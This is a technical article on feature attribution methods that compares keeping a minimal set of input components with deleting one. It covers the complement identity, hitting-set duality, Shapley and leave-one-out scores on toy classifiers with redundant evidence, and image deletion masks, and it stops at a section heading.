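# Feature attribution by preserving or destroying a prediction: relevant sets, relevance orderings and greedy search

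## Two ways to ask which input components matter

Feature attribution in machine learning tries to establish which parts of an input a model's prediction depended on. A model here is a function that takes an input and returns a prediction. An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label such as "seal", usually with a score between 0 and 1 for that label; a credit model takes one row of a table and returns "approve" or "decline". A trained neural network has too many parameters for anyone to explain a prediction by inspecting them, so many attribution methods experiment on the input instead. They split the input into n components (the pixels of an image, the words of a review, the columns of a table), remove some of them and record what happens to the prediction. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 25 such methods in *Explaining by Removing*.

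Feature attribution methods return either a ranking or a set of input components. *Interpretable Neural Networks with Frank-Wolfe* (Macdonald, Besançon and Pokutta, 2021) describes the usual goal as scoring every component by its relevance to the prediction. Image researchers draw these scores as a heatmap, and sorting them gives a ranking. Other methods return only the set of components that mattered, which Covert and colleagues treat as a coarse attribution with two possible scores.

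We can test which components matter by removing some of them in one of two ways. In the productive formulation, we keep a small set, remove everything else and check that the prediction survives. In the destructive formulation, we remove a small set, keep everything else and check that the prediction fails. Both formulations give the same set for some inputs, but they give different sets when the input contains the same evidence twice, because keeping either copy preserves the prediction while destroying it requires removing both.

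### Removing a component

A classifier built for 50,176 pixels cannot run on 50,175, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another one, which the removal rule specifies.

The rule that needs the least computation replaces each removed component with a fixed baseline value, such as zero, mid-grey or the component's average over the data. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, use the average, partly because zeros disturbed their models' predictions more. Another rule draws replacements at random and measures the average effect on the prediction. The distribution of the draws may or may not depend on the values of the kept components, and the two choices can give different results. The strictest rule counts a prediction as preserved only if it holds for every value the removed components could take. Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Do Feature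 Interactions Break Explainability?*, use a local version, in which the removed components may take any value within a set distance of the original input.

Each rule turns a set of kept components into a number. Write N for the set of all n components, x for the input, f for the model, and (x_S, z) for the input that agrees with x on the components in S and with z everywhere else. The keep function v(S) is the model's support for its original prediction when only the components in S are kept:

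- With a fixed baseline b, v(S) is the model's score for the original label on (x_S, b).
- With random values Z, v(S) is the probability that f(x_S, Z) = f(x).
- With any value allowed, v(S) is 1 if f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every possible z, and 0 otherwise.

The choice of rule can change the answer, sometimes in a predictable direction. Suppose preserving a prediction means keeping its label. A set that preserves the label whatever values the other components take also preserves it when they take any particular baseline values. Switching from a baseline to the any-value rule can therefore only enlarge the smallest set that preserves the label, and can only shrink the smallest set whose removal can change it.

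A baseline also carries information of its own. In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) give the example of a region painted green, which may register as grass and raise the classifier's score for "giraffe". Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, tried constant colour, noise and blur, and found that constant colour and noise created misleading artefacts more easily than blur. But a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain, and Covert and colleagues argue that blurring does not fully remove anything, since the blurred pixels still depend on the originals. If a baseline happens to equal the component's own value, "removing" the component changes nothing. The results can still be useful, but any claim about which components matter is relative to a removal rule.

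### Two problems and one table of values

Fix a threshold δ that the full input meets, so that v(N) ≥ δ. A preserving set is a set S with v(S) ≥ δ. A destroying set is a set S whose removal takes v below the threshold, so that v(N \ S) < δ, where N \ S is the complement of S, meaning every component outside it. The two problems are then:

- Productive: find the smallest S with v(S) ≥ δ.
- Destructive: find the smallest S with v(N \ S) < δ.

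A short argument links them. Take any set S and call its complement T. Removing S means keeping T, so S destroys the prediction exactly when v(T) < δ, which is to say exactly when T fails to preserve it. Since S has n − |T| components, making S as small as possible means making T as large as possible:

size of the smallest destroying set = n − size of the largest non-preserving set.

Both problems can be solved from the same table of 2ⁿ values, one for every subset of the components, so the second problem requires no new experiments. The search for the productive solution starts at the empty set and moves up in size until some set passes the threshold. The search for the destructive solution starts at the full input and moves down in size until some set fails it. The two solutions are at different places in the table, and one does not in general determine the other.

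The table quickly becomes too large to fill in. With 20 components it has 1,048,576 entries. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, with each pixel as a component, the number of entries has more than 15,000 digits. Covert and colleagues note that, without simplifying assumptions, solving several of these optimisation problems exactly requires going through all the subsets, and finding a smallest preserving set is computationally hard even for some simple classes of model.

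If v(∅) ≥ δ, the prediction is preserved even when every component is removed, so the smallest preserving set is empty. Carter and colleagues have their algorithm return no set in this case. They reason that the model would probably reach the same decision by default for a vast number of inputs, so it is hard to say what about this input was responsible.

The complement identity requires preserving and destroying sets to be defined with the same removal rule and the same threshold on v, and published definitions do not always do this. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) defines both problems as a search for the smallest set whose value reaches δ, but uses a separate value function for each. Under the random-value rule, the destructive value of S is the probability that the prediction changes, which equals 1 − v(N \ S). With δ = 0.9, S is preserving if v(S) is at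 least 0.9, and destroying if v(N \ S) is at most 0.1. If v(N \ S) is 0.5, S does not destroy the prediction and N \ S does not preserve it, so the identity fails. The identity holds again if S counts as destroying whenever the probability of change is above 1 − δ.

Care is also needed at δ = 1, where Bassan and colleagues say the probabilistic definitions reduce to the any-value ones. This is true for preserving sets if every completion has positive probability. For destroying sets, the any-value definition requires only that some change of values flips the prediction, so its probabilistic counterpart is a probability of change above zero, not a probability of 1. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) also leaves a gap between its two conditions. A sufficient set must bring the output close to the original prediction, and removing a necessary set must bring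 it close to the output with everything removed, so an output halfway between the two meets neither condition.

### An OR and an AND

The smallest case where the two problems disagree has two components. Both equal 1 in the input, the baseline is 0, and the threshold is 1. The model is either an OR, which outputs 1 if at least one component is 1, or an AND, which outputs 1 only if both are.

| Components kept | v for the OR | v for the AND |
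|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 only | 1 | 0 |
| 2 only | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 |

For the OR, keeping either component preserves the prediction, and destroying it requires removing both. For the AND, preserving the prediction requires keeping both components, and removing either one destroys it. These counts agree with the identity, since the largest non-preserving set is empty for the OR (2 − 0 = 2) and has one component for the AND (2 − 1 = 1). The OR is the case of redundancy, where more than one set preserves the prediction, here two sets with no component in common.

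The two approaches can also disagree when a method tests components one at a time. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures a component's necessity by changing it alone and counting how often the output flips, and its sufficiency by fixing it and varying all the others. Component 1 is sufficient but has zero necessity in the OR, while in the AND it is fully necessary but not sufficient. A researcher who ran only the necessity test on the OR would conclude that neither component mattered.

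Dabkowski and Gal and *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* both propose objectives that combine the two criteria, seeking a set that both preserves and destroys the prediction. In the toy case, {1, 2} is the only such set for both the OR and the AND, so the combined requirement does not distinguish duplicated evidence from evidence that works only jointly.

The threshold can blur the same distinction. Suppose we replace removed components with fair coin flips instead of zeros. In the AND, keeping one component now preserves the prediction with probability 1/2, and keeping none does so with probability 1/4. At δ = 0.9 the answers are the same as before. At δ = 0.5, keeping one component is enough to preserve the prediction and destroying it requires removing both, which was the pattern of the OR, even though the model is still the AND.

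### Smallest sets, irreducible sets and orderings

"Minimal" has two meanings in this literature. A smallest set has the fewest components of all sets that qualify, while an irreducible set has no proper subset that also qualifies. Every smallest set is irreducible, but an irreducible set can be much larger than the smallest. Bassan and colleagues give the example x₁ OR (x₂ AND x₃), with all three components equal to 1. Keeping component 1 guarantees the output, so {1} is a smallest preserving set. The set {2, 3} also guarantees the output, and it is irreducible because removing either component loses the guarantee. If the AND had 99 components instead of two, the two sets would have sizes 1 and 99.

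Swapping the connectives to get x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃) gives a corresponding example for destroying sets. Removing component 1 alone destroys the prediction, while {2, 3} is an irreducible destroying set of size two.

A relevant set has to be minimal in some sense because, as *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) points out in defence of irreducibility, the whole input trivially preserves its own prediction. In practice, most formal methods require only irreducibility, because irreducible sets are easier to compute. Refaeli and colleagues describe the standard procedure, which starts with all components, tries them one at a time, and deletes each one that can provably be removed without changing the prediction. The result can depend strongly on the order in which components are tried. In the three-component example, trying component 1 first leaves {2, 3}, and trying it last leaves {1}.

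Deleting one component at a time is guaranteed to give an irreducible set only if v is monotone, meaning that keeping more components never lowers it. Under the any-value rule, v is monotone. Under the random-value rule it may not be, and *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (2021) connects this difficulty with the apparent hardness of computing such sets. Suppose the model is x₁ OR (NOT x₂), the input is (0, 0), and each removed component is replaced by a fair coin flip. Keeping nothing gives v = 3/4, but keeping only component 1 gives v = 1/2, because x₁ = 0 makes the prediction less likely. With δ = 0.6, removing component 2 destroys the prediction, and removing component 1 as well restores it.

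A relevance ordering, unlike either sort of set, ranks all n components, and its first k entries serve as the chosen set for every size k. Macdonald and colleagues argue that users of a heatmap need this order, since the exact score of a single component often means little. An ordering is also easy to test, because one can add or remove components in ranked order and plot v after each step. But it may not give the best set at every size, because its sets are nested, each containing the one before, and the best sets need not be.

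Suppose a model has three input components, and v is 0.6 when only component 1 is kept and 0.3 when only component 2 or only component 3 is kept. Keeping components 2 and 3 gives 1.0, keeping either of the other pairs gives 0.7, keeping all three gives 1.0, and keeping none gives 0. The smallest preserving set is {1} at a threshold of 0.5 and {2, 3} at a threshold of 0.9. An ordering that starts with component 1 can't have components 2 and 3 as its first two entries, so no ordering gives the smallest preserving set at both thresholds. Component 1 is also the best single component to keep for preserving the prediction but the worst to remove for destroying it, because removing it leaves v at 1.0, while removing component 2 or component 3 lowers v to 0.7.

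### Names in the literature

Researchers in image classification, formal logic and statistics came to these problems largely separately and never agreed on standard terms. For example, an irreducible preserving set under the any-value rule is called a prime implicant explanation, an abductive explanation or a sufficient reason. *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* uses "abductive" for this set and "contrastive" for its destroying counterpart.

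| Work | Set to keep | Set to remove | Removal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi | preservation game | deletion game | constant colour, noise or blur |
| Dabkowski and Gal | smallest sufficient region | smallest destroying region | blur, or random colour with noise |
| Carter and colleagues | sufficient input subset | – | average value |
| Covert and colleagues | high-value subset | low-value subset | varies by method |
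| *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* | δ-relevant set | – | random value |
| Bassan and colleagues | sufficient reason | contrastive reason | any value or random value |
| *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations* | abductive explanation | contrastive explanation | any value |
| *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* | sufficient set | necessary set | random value, averaged |

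Two of these names are easy to misread. A "low-value subset" is a set whose removal leaves a low value, but the set itself may have a high value. Calling a destroying set "necessary" is also imprecise. In propositional logic, as *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) sets out, a condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome implies the condition. The destroying set of the OR is {1, 2}, but an output of 1 does not imply that both components are 1, or that either one in particular is. A weaker relation holds whenever v is monotone: every preserving set shares at least one component with every destroying set.

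## A small classifier with duplicated evidence

The classifier in this example takes an input of 15 binary components in five groups of three. It outputs 1 if all three components of at least one group are 1. In the input we want to explain, all 15 components are 1, so each of the five groups is enough to produce the output. A removed component counts as 0, and the threshold δ is 1. The keep function v(S) is therefore 1 if S contains a complete group and 0 otherwise.

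Preserving the output takes one complete group, so there are 5 smallest preserving sets, each with 3 components. These are the only irreducible ones, since every other preserving set is a complete group plus spare components. Destroying the output means breaking all five groups, which takes at least one component from each, so the smallest destroying sets have 5 components. With three choices in each group, there are 3⁵ = 243 of them. The complement identity gives the same size, because the largest set that fails to preserve the output has two components from every group, or 10 of the 15, and 15 − 10 = 5.

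The smallest destroying sets are larger than the smallest preserving sets but easier to find by random sampling. Of the 3,003 sets of five components, 243 destroy the output, or about 1 in 12. Of the 455 sets of three, only 5 preserve it, or 1 in 91. With a sixth group, the smallest destroying sets would have six components, and there would be 729 of them. The smallest preserving sets would still have three.

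These answers stay the same under the any-value rule, because zeros are the worst values the removed components could take. If fair coin flips replace the removed components instead, the smallest preserving set at δ = 0.9 still has 3 components. But removing one component from each group leaves v at 31/32, since the output changes only if all five coins land on 0. Bringing v below 0.9 requires removing 8 components, two from each of three groups and one from each of the other two, which gives v = 1 − (3/4)³(1/2)² ≈ 0.895.

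The output of a threshold classifier is even harder to destroy. Suppose the input has nine components, all equal to 1, and the classifier outputs 1 if at least three components are 1. Any three components preserve the output, so there are 84 smallest preserving sets. Destroying the output means leaving at most two components, so the smallest destroying sets have seven components, and there are 36 of them. The smallest preserving sets have three components in both classifiers, but destroying the output takes a third of the components in the grouped classifier and seven ninths in the threshold classifier.

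### Hitting-set duality

In the grouped classifier, the groups are the irreducible preserving sets, and a set destroys the output exactly when it shares a component with every group. This is an instance of a general theorem about hitting sets. A set hits a family of sets if it shares at least one component with each of them, and it is a minimal hitting set if no proper subset also hits them all. In *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved that, under the any-value rule, the irreducible destroying sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the irreducible preserving sets, and the irreducible preserving sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the irreducible destroying sets.

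Their proof relies on a result from fault diagnosis. In *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), Reiter studied how to identify the faulty parts of a system whose observed behaviour conflicts with its description. A conflict set is a set of parts that cannot all be working, given what was observed. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts whose failure would account for the observation. Every conflict set must contain at least one faulty part, so a diagnosis must include at least one part from each conflict set. A set that does this is called a hitting set, and Reiter showed that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets.

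*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) translates explanation into diagnosis by treating each input component as a part that "works" when it keeps its original value. The observation is that the model did not give its original prediction. A set of components that cannot all have kept their values is then a preserving set, and a diagnosis is an irreducible destroying set. Marques-Silva grants that the translation may look somewhat artificial, but it lets explainability researchers reuse decades of diagnosis algorithms.

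A short, direct proof applies to any monotone v, whatever the removal rule. A set D destroys the prediction exactly when its complement N \ D does not preserve it.

1. Suppose D hits every preserving set. D does not hit its own complement, so N \ D can't be a preserving set, and D destroys the prediction.
2. Suppose D misses some preserving set S. Then S lies inside N \ D. Since v is monotone, v(N \ D) ≥ v(S) ≥ δ, so D does not destroy the prediction.

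The destroying sets are therefore exactly the sets that hit every preserving set. Every preserving set contains an irreducible one, so the irreducible destroying sets are the minimal hitting sets of the irreducible preserving sets. Likewise, the preserving sets are exactly the sets that hit every destroying set. If S hits every destroying set, then N \ S is not a destroying set, so S preserves the prediction. If S misses a destroying set D, then S lies inside N \ D, so v(S) ≤ v(N \ D) < δ and S does not preserve the prediction.

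It follows, as Marques-Silva also states, that a component belongs to some irreducible preserving set exactly when it belongs to some irreducible destroying set. If a component i is in an irreducible preserving set S, then S without i misses at least one irreducible destroying set. That destroying set meets S only at i, so it contains i. The same components therefore matter in the productive and destructive formulations, but the formulations differ in how they group those components and how many they need.

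The duality also gives a lower bound on the size of a destroying set. If there are m disjoint preserving sets, a destroying set must include a component from each, so it has at least m components. For the grouped classifier, the five groups are disjoint preserving sets, and the bound of 5 is exact. The bound is weak for the threshold classifier, whose nine components contain at most three disjoint preserving sets of three. This gives a bound of 3, but the smallest destroying set has 7 components, because counting disjoint sets does not account for the redundancy from overlapping preserving sets. Similarly, the number of disjoint destroying sets is a lower bound on the size of a preserving set. The grouped classifier has three disjoint destroying sets (the first, second and third members of every group), so every preserving set has at least 3 components.

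### Where the duality fails

Only step 2 of the proof uses monotonicity. Without it, a set that hits every preserving set still destroys the prediction, but other sets may too. Suppose a model with three components outputs 1 if exactly one of components 1 and 2 is 1, or if all three components are 1. The input is (1, 1, 1) and removed components become 0. The irreducible preserving sets are {1} and {2}, which are disjoint, so the bound would require removing at least two components. But removing component 3 alone gives (1, 1, 0), for which the model outputs 0. So {3} is a destroying set that hits neither irreducible preserving set, and the bound is false.

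The duality holds for every model under the any-value rule, where v is always monotone. With a fixed baseline or random values, whether it holds depends on the model, and there is usually no reason to expect it to hold for a neural network.

The duality also requires an exact test of preservation. Refaeli and colleagues study models that add up the outputs of several small networks, and one of their algorithms uses a cautious test. It evaluates each small network at that network's own worst-case values for the removed inputs, even if no single input could supply all of those values at once. Any set that passes preserves the prediction, but a set that fails may still preserve it, in which case its complement does not destroy the prediction. For this reason they do not dualise the algorithm, and they leave finding a provably smallest destroying set for these models to future work.

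Finally, "destroy" has to mean changing the prediction to any other outcome. If a bank's model has three outcomes and an applicant asks what would turn "decline" into "approve", the relevant sets are those that can produce "approve", and Ignatiev and colleagues note that their theorem does not cover these. Also, under the any-value rule, not every change to a destroying set flips the prediction. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) give the example (x₁ AND x₂) OR x₃ in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, with the input (1, 0, 0) and output 0. The irreducible destroying sets are {2} and {3}, and the only irreducible preserving set is {2, 3}. To guarantee a new prediction, they specify new values for some components and hold others fixed. Setting x₂ to 1 while holding x₁ at 1 guarantees an output of 1, whatever x₃ is.

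### Listing the sets

Because of duality, a single search can find both kinds of set. Yu, Farr and colleagues (2023) describe such a procedure in *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution*. It keeps a list of the irreducible preserving sets found so far and computes a minimal hitting set Y of that list. If removing Y can change the prediction, Y is an irreducible destroying set. If it can't, the complement of Y preserves the prediction, and deleting its components one at a time yields an irreducible preserving set not yet on the list.

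On the grouped classifier, the procedure starts with an empty list, so it first proposes removing nothing. That fails, and deletion from the full input finds one of the groups. The next proposal removes a single component from that group. This leaves the other four groups intact, and deletion finds one of them. After five failures the list holds all five groups, and each of the next 243 proposals is a destroying set. The run takes 313 evaluations of v (248 to check proposals and 65 for the deletions), compared with 32,768 entries in the full table. This count excludes the work of generating the proposals, which can be considerable for a large model.

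In their 2020 experiments, Ignatiev and colleagues adapted algorithms of this kind to list every irreducible preserving set and every irreducible destroying set for each prediction in six tabular datasets. The models were boosted trees with 50 trees per class; a boosted tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The averages ranged from 1.8 preserving and 2.0 destroying sets per prediction on a lending dataset to 59.2 and 66.8 on the German dataset. Most of these predictions were therefore redundant, in the sense that they had more than one irreducible preserving set.

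Preserving sets, however, tended to be larger than destroying sets, the opposite of the pattern in the grouped classifier. Destroying sets averaged between 1.4 and 3.6 components, and in many cases a destroying set was a single component. By duality, a component that destroys the prediction on its own belongs to every preserving set, so no two preserving sets can be disjoint. The redundancy in these models came largely from overlapping sets that shared a few indispensable components. Shallow trees on tabular data are a narrow sample, though, and an image has many more opportunities for separate copies of the same evidence.

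### Scores for single components

The simplest score for a single component is the leave-one-out score, the drop in v when that component is removed from the full input: v(N) − v(N \ {i}). *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses it as the reference for a feature's true contribution and evaluates faster methods by how closely they match it. Computing it takes one run of the model per component.

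In the grouped classifier, every leave-one-out score is 0 because removing any one component leaves four complete groups. Removing two, three or four components still leaves at least one complete group, so the output stays at 1 in all 1,940 experiments that remove between one and four components. When v is monotone and takes only the values 0 and 1, a component has a nonzero leave-one-out score exactly when it belongs to every preserving set. No component does here, because none belongs to more than one group. A method that matched leave-one-out perfectly would therefore treat every component as if it didn't matter.

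*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same collapse for AI agents working together on a task. When each agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out credit vanishes because the clone of any removed agent still does the same work. Leave-one-out gives too much credit when pieces of evidence work only jointly. In an example from You and colleagues, a model multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. Setting any one of them to zero lowers the output by 24, so the scores add up to 72, three times the output.

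Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, avoid the zeros. The Shapley value of a component is the average rise in v when it is added, if components are added to an empty input one at a time in random order. For the grouped classifier, only the component that completes the first group raises v from 0 to 1 in each order. All 15 components play the same role, so each does this in 1/15 of the orders and has a Shapley value of 1/15.

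These values are fair in that they divide the credit equally, but they do not reveal the redundancy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves this for two identical models, either of which is sufficient alone. Each receives a Shapley value of 1/2, although either could be removed without loss. This example has the same table of values as the two-component OR. The two-component AND also gives each component 1/2, because the component added last always raises v from 0 to 1. Leave-one-out does distinguish the two cases, scoring each component 0 in the OR and 1 in the AND.

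Yu and colleagues study formal feature attribution, which scores a component by the proportion of irreducible preserving sets that contain it. In the grouped classifier each component belongs to one of the five groups, so every score is 1/5. Computing the score is hard in general, and they prove that it remains hard even when the full list of destroying sets is given and each of those sets has only two components. Such sets can be drawn as the edges of a graph. The irreducible preserving sets are then the minimal sets of nodes that touch every edge, and nobody knows how to count these efficiently.

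Even all three scores together do not determine the answer to the destructive question. Compare the grouped classifier with a threshold classifier that has the same number of components and outputs 1 if at least 3 of the 15 are 1:

| | Any complete group of 3 | At least 3 of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest preserving set | 3 components (5 sets) | 3 components (455 sets) |
| Smallest destroying set | 5 components (243 sets) | 13 components (105 sets) |
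| Leave-one-out score of each component | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of each component | 1/15 | 1/15 |
| Formal feature attribution of each component | 1/5 | 1/5 |

Each component has the same score in both classifiers, but the smallest destroying set has 5 components in one and 13 in the other. No method that uses only these scores could return the right size for both.

A stronger criticism of Shapley values is that they can be wrong about which components matter at all. In *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, Marques-Silva (2023) gives a truth table over four binary components and explains its output of 0 for the input (0, 0, 1, 1). Changing component 2 alone can flip the output, and so can changing components 1 and 4 together. By duality, the irreducible preserving sets are {1, 2} and {2, 4}, and neither contains component 3. Yet Marques-Silva computes Shapley values of −0.125, −0.333,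 0.083 and 0 for components 1 to 4. Component 3 gets a nonzero score, while component 4, which can help guarantee the output, gets zero.

The example is correct, but it compares scores and sets that come from different removal rules. The Shapley values average the output over random values of the removed components, while the sets must preserve the prediction for any values of those components. If we compute Shapley values from the any-value keep function instead, they are 1/6, 2/3, 0 and 1/6, and the discrepancy disappears. In general, when v is monotone and takes only the values 0 and 1, a component has a positive Shapley value exactly when it belongs to some irreducible preserving set. The example does show that Shapley values under random replacement are not a reliable guide to what guarantees a prediction.

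Ignatiev and colleagues compared scores and sets on images in a 2020 experiment. They trained boosted trees to tell real handwritten digits from generated ones and listed small destroying sets for individual images. For one real image of a 6, changing a single pixel near the edge could flip the prediction, apparently because the generator tended to leave grey pixels there. In the middle of the image, some pairs of pixels could flip the prediction together though neither pixel could alone, so testing one pixel at a time would have missed them. Many of these pixels had high scores from SHAP, a popular method that approximates Shapley values. Over 100 images, 40% of the top SHAP pixels also belonged to the small destroying sets. Chance would give about 8%, so the scores and sets are related, but most of the top SHAP pixels were not in the sets.

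### Rankings with tied scores

If every component has the same score, the tie-breaking rule determines the ranking. Suppose a program breaks ties by position in the input, and the input lists the components of the grouped classifier group by group. The first 3 components in the ranking then preserve the output. But removing components in that order removes one whole group at a time, so the last group is still complete after 12 removals, and the output fails only at the 13th.

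Suppose the input lists the first member of every group, then the second member of every group, then the third. Removing the first 5 components destroys the output. When components are kept in the same order, v stays at 0 until the 11th, because the first 10 leave every group one member short. On this classifier, 11 and 13 are the worst results any ranking can give, and simply reordering the columns can produce both.

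Breaking ties at random is safer, but on average it still takes about 8 components to preserve the output and about 8 to destroy it, when 3 and 5 are possible. No single ranking achieves both minimums. A ranking that starts with a complete group still has to reach the other four groups, so it destroys the output at the 7th component at the earliest. A ranking that starts with one component from each group needs two more to complete a group, so it can't preserve the output before the 7th component. The smallest set that both preserves and destroys the output has 7 components. Looking one component ahead wouldn't help a greedy search, because every choice looks the same at the first step, whether the aim is to preserve the output or destroy it.

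Ties do no harm in the threshold classifiers. Any 3 of the nine components preserve the output and any 7 destroy it, so the components are interchangeable. Equal scores are therefore sensible, and every ranking is equally good. In the grouped classifier, the components are interchangeable only when considered one at a time. Once we have kept one member of a group, the other two members matter more than the twelve components outside the group, and a fixed list of scores cannot represent that.

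### Redundancy in the data

So far, the redundancy has been in the model, which accepts every combination of component values and gives the same output for several separate reasons. Redundancy can also come from the data, when two inputs always vary together.

*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example with two hazard sensors, each reading 0 or 1. A controller brakes at 00, steers at 01, and continues at 10 and 11. We want to know which sensors we can remove and still recover the right action for every input the controller may receive, rather than for one prediction. If all four combinations can occur, we need both sensors. If only 00 and 11 occur, either sensor alone separates braking from continuing, so we can discard the other. The controller is the same in both cases, and the sensors are interchangeable in the second only because the mixed readings never occur.

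The hitting-set argument explains the difference. For every pair of inputs that require different actions, we must keep at least one sensor on which the two inputs differ. When only 00 and 11 occur, there is one such pair, and it differs on both sensors, so keeping either one is enough. When all combinations occur, we can go from any input to any other by changing, one at a time, the sensor readings on which they differ. If the two inputs require different actions, some step must change the required action. The sensor changed at that step is indispensable, because two inputs that differ only there require different actions. Every pair that requires different actions therefore differs on some indispensable sensor, so keeping all the indispensable sensors is enough. Hence there is exactly one smallest set, as Simas proves, and interchangeable alternatives can arise only if some combinations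 are missing.

This result is consistent with the five preserving sets of the grouped classifier, because those sets concern a single prediction. Bassan and colleagues call a set that is sufficient for every possible input a global sufficient reason. The grouped classifier's only global sufficient reason is the full set of 15 components, because when one group is complete and all other components are 0, changing any member of that group changes the output. The group's three components are still enough to explain that one prediction.

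Missing combinations can also affect the explanation of a single prediction, through the removal rule. Suppose a model returns x₁ and ignores x₂, and in the data x₂ always equals x₁ and each value occurs half the time. The input is (1, 1) and the threshold is 1. With a baseline of 0, the only irreducible preserving set is {1}, and removing component 1 destroys the prediction. If we instead draw the removed values from the data, conditional on the kept ones, keeping x₂ = 1 forces x₁ = 1. Then {2} also preserves the prediction, and destroying it requires removing both components. The explanation is now the same as for the OR, although the model ignores x₂. Here the baseline is the right choice for learning what the model computes, but there is reason to prefer conditional draws for learning which measurements carry enough information to predict the output.

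Duplicated columns also disturb commonly used attribution scores. *MCIR* (2026) tested attribution methods on datasets with near-copies of existing columns. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree models, spread the score across the correlated copies. Permutation importance, which measures the loss in accuracy after shuffling a column, could fall when a substitute column was available. The paper's proposed method kept more of the score on the original column, but according to the paper, it can't separate statistically identical copies without a tie-breaking rule or outside information about which column is the original.

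Simas also measured how much redundancy of this kind a trained model can have. The model was a decision tree that classifies images of digits from 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 distinct images held out from training, 11 blocks were enough to recover every prediction. Over all 4¹⁶ possible inputs, about 4.3 billion, the smallest sufficient set had 15 blocks. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas found a pair of inputs that would look the same without that block but receive different predictions.

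## Image masks that keep a region or delete it

A photograph has far too many pixels for the exhaustive searches that work on 15 components or 16 blocks. Image researchers usually relax the problem by giving each pixel a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept), then adjusting all the numbers together with gradient descent, the method also used to train neural networks. This is fast, but it isn't guaranteed to find a smallest set, or even an irreducible one.

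### The deletion game and the preservation game

Fong and Vedaldi collect these numbers in a mask m, with one value m(u) for each pixel u. If the replacement is a constant colour or noise, a mask value of 0.7 mixes 70% of the original pixel with 30% of the replacement. If it is blur, the mask value controls how strongly the image blurs around that pixel, up to a standard deviation of 10 pixels. (The printed blur formula has the strongest blur at m = 1, the reverse of the paper's convention elsewhere, which is probably a slip.)

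Write Φ(x; m) for the masked image and f_c for the network's score for the class c that we want to explain. The two objectives are:

- Deletion game: minimise λ Σ(1 − m(u)) + f_c(Φ(x; m)).
- Preservation game: minimise λ Σ m(u) − f_c(Φ(x; m)).

The sums penalise the number of pixels deleted in the first objective and kept in the second. Neither objective contains a threshold δ. The weight λ is the penalty per pixel, so deleting another pixel improves the first objective only if it lowers the score by more than λ.

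The penalty λ per component can by itself make the two games disagree. In the grouped classifier of the previous section, where any complete group of three components is enough, keeping one group adds a penalty of 3λ and raises the score from 0 to 1, which is a net gain if λ is below 1/3. The score falls only when at least one component is deleted from each of the five groups, which adds a penalty of at least 5λ and is a net gain only if λ is below 1/5. At λ = 1/4, the preservation game returns one group and the deletion game deletes nothing.

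To solve either game, Fong and Vedaldi compute the derivative of the objective with respect to every mask value, change all the values slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, and repeat this 300 times. Because all the values change at once, the search can find pixels that matter only in combination.

Redundancy can still hinder a gradient-based search. Suppose we smooth the grouped classifier by treating each mask value as the probability of keeping that component. When every value is 1, the derivative of the score is zero for every component, as are the leave-one-out scores. A deletion search that started from the full input would be guided only by the size penalty. Fong and Vedaldi instead start by blurring a disc in the centre of the image, the smallest that achieves 99% of the drop in score from blurring the whole image. This avoids the point where the derivatives are zero,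 though that may not be why they chose it.

A second problem is that the optimiser may find a mask that changes the network's prediction without removing the object. In one of their examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it drew sharp artefacts into the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. To guard against this, they optimise a coarse 28 by 28 mask and enlarge it, penalise differences between neighbouring values (a total-variation penalty), and shift the image randomly by a few pixels at each step. The resulting masks are smooth blobs, so "smallest" here means smallest among smooth regions.

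### Experiments with deletion masks

Fong and Vedaldi ran their experiments with the deletion game, mostly on GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photo collection. To compare the sizes of the regions highlighted by several attribution methods, they drew the tightest box around each region, blurred the inside and recorded the score. On average, the boxes that suppressed the score by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99% were smallest for their masks. They also turned the masks for 5,000 images into simplified on-off masks and replaced the masked regions with blur, constant colour or noise. The score fell quickly with all three replacements, which suggests that the regions were not specific to blur.

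For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", deleting the spoon lowered the score more than deleting the jar of sauce, apparently because many training pictures of that class contain spoons. In a picture of a truck, another method had highlighted the back bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the truck score from 0.717 to 0.850. The keep function was therefore not monotone on this image, so the hitting-set duality is not guaranteed to hold there. In each of 76 animal classes (3,558 images in total), the masks deleted eyes more strongly than feet on average. The difference was large for tigers and slight for bison.

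Fong and Vedaldi describe the face of a dog, the upper half of a truck and the chocolate-sauce spoon as "minimally sufficient" parts. A deletion mask shows only that the network loses the label without the dog's face. The face would be sufficient if the network kept the label when it saw nothing else.

### One seal is enough to keep, but not to delete

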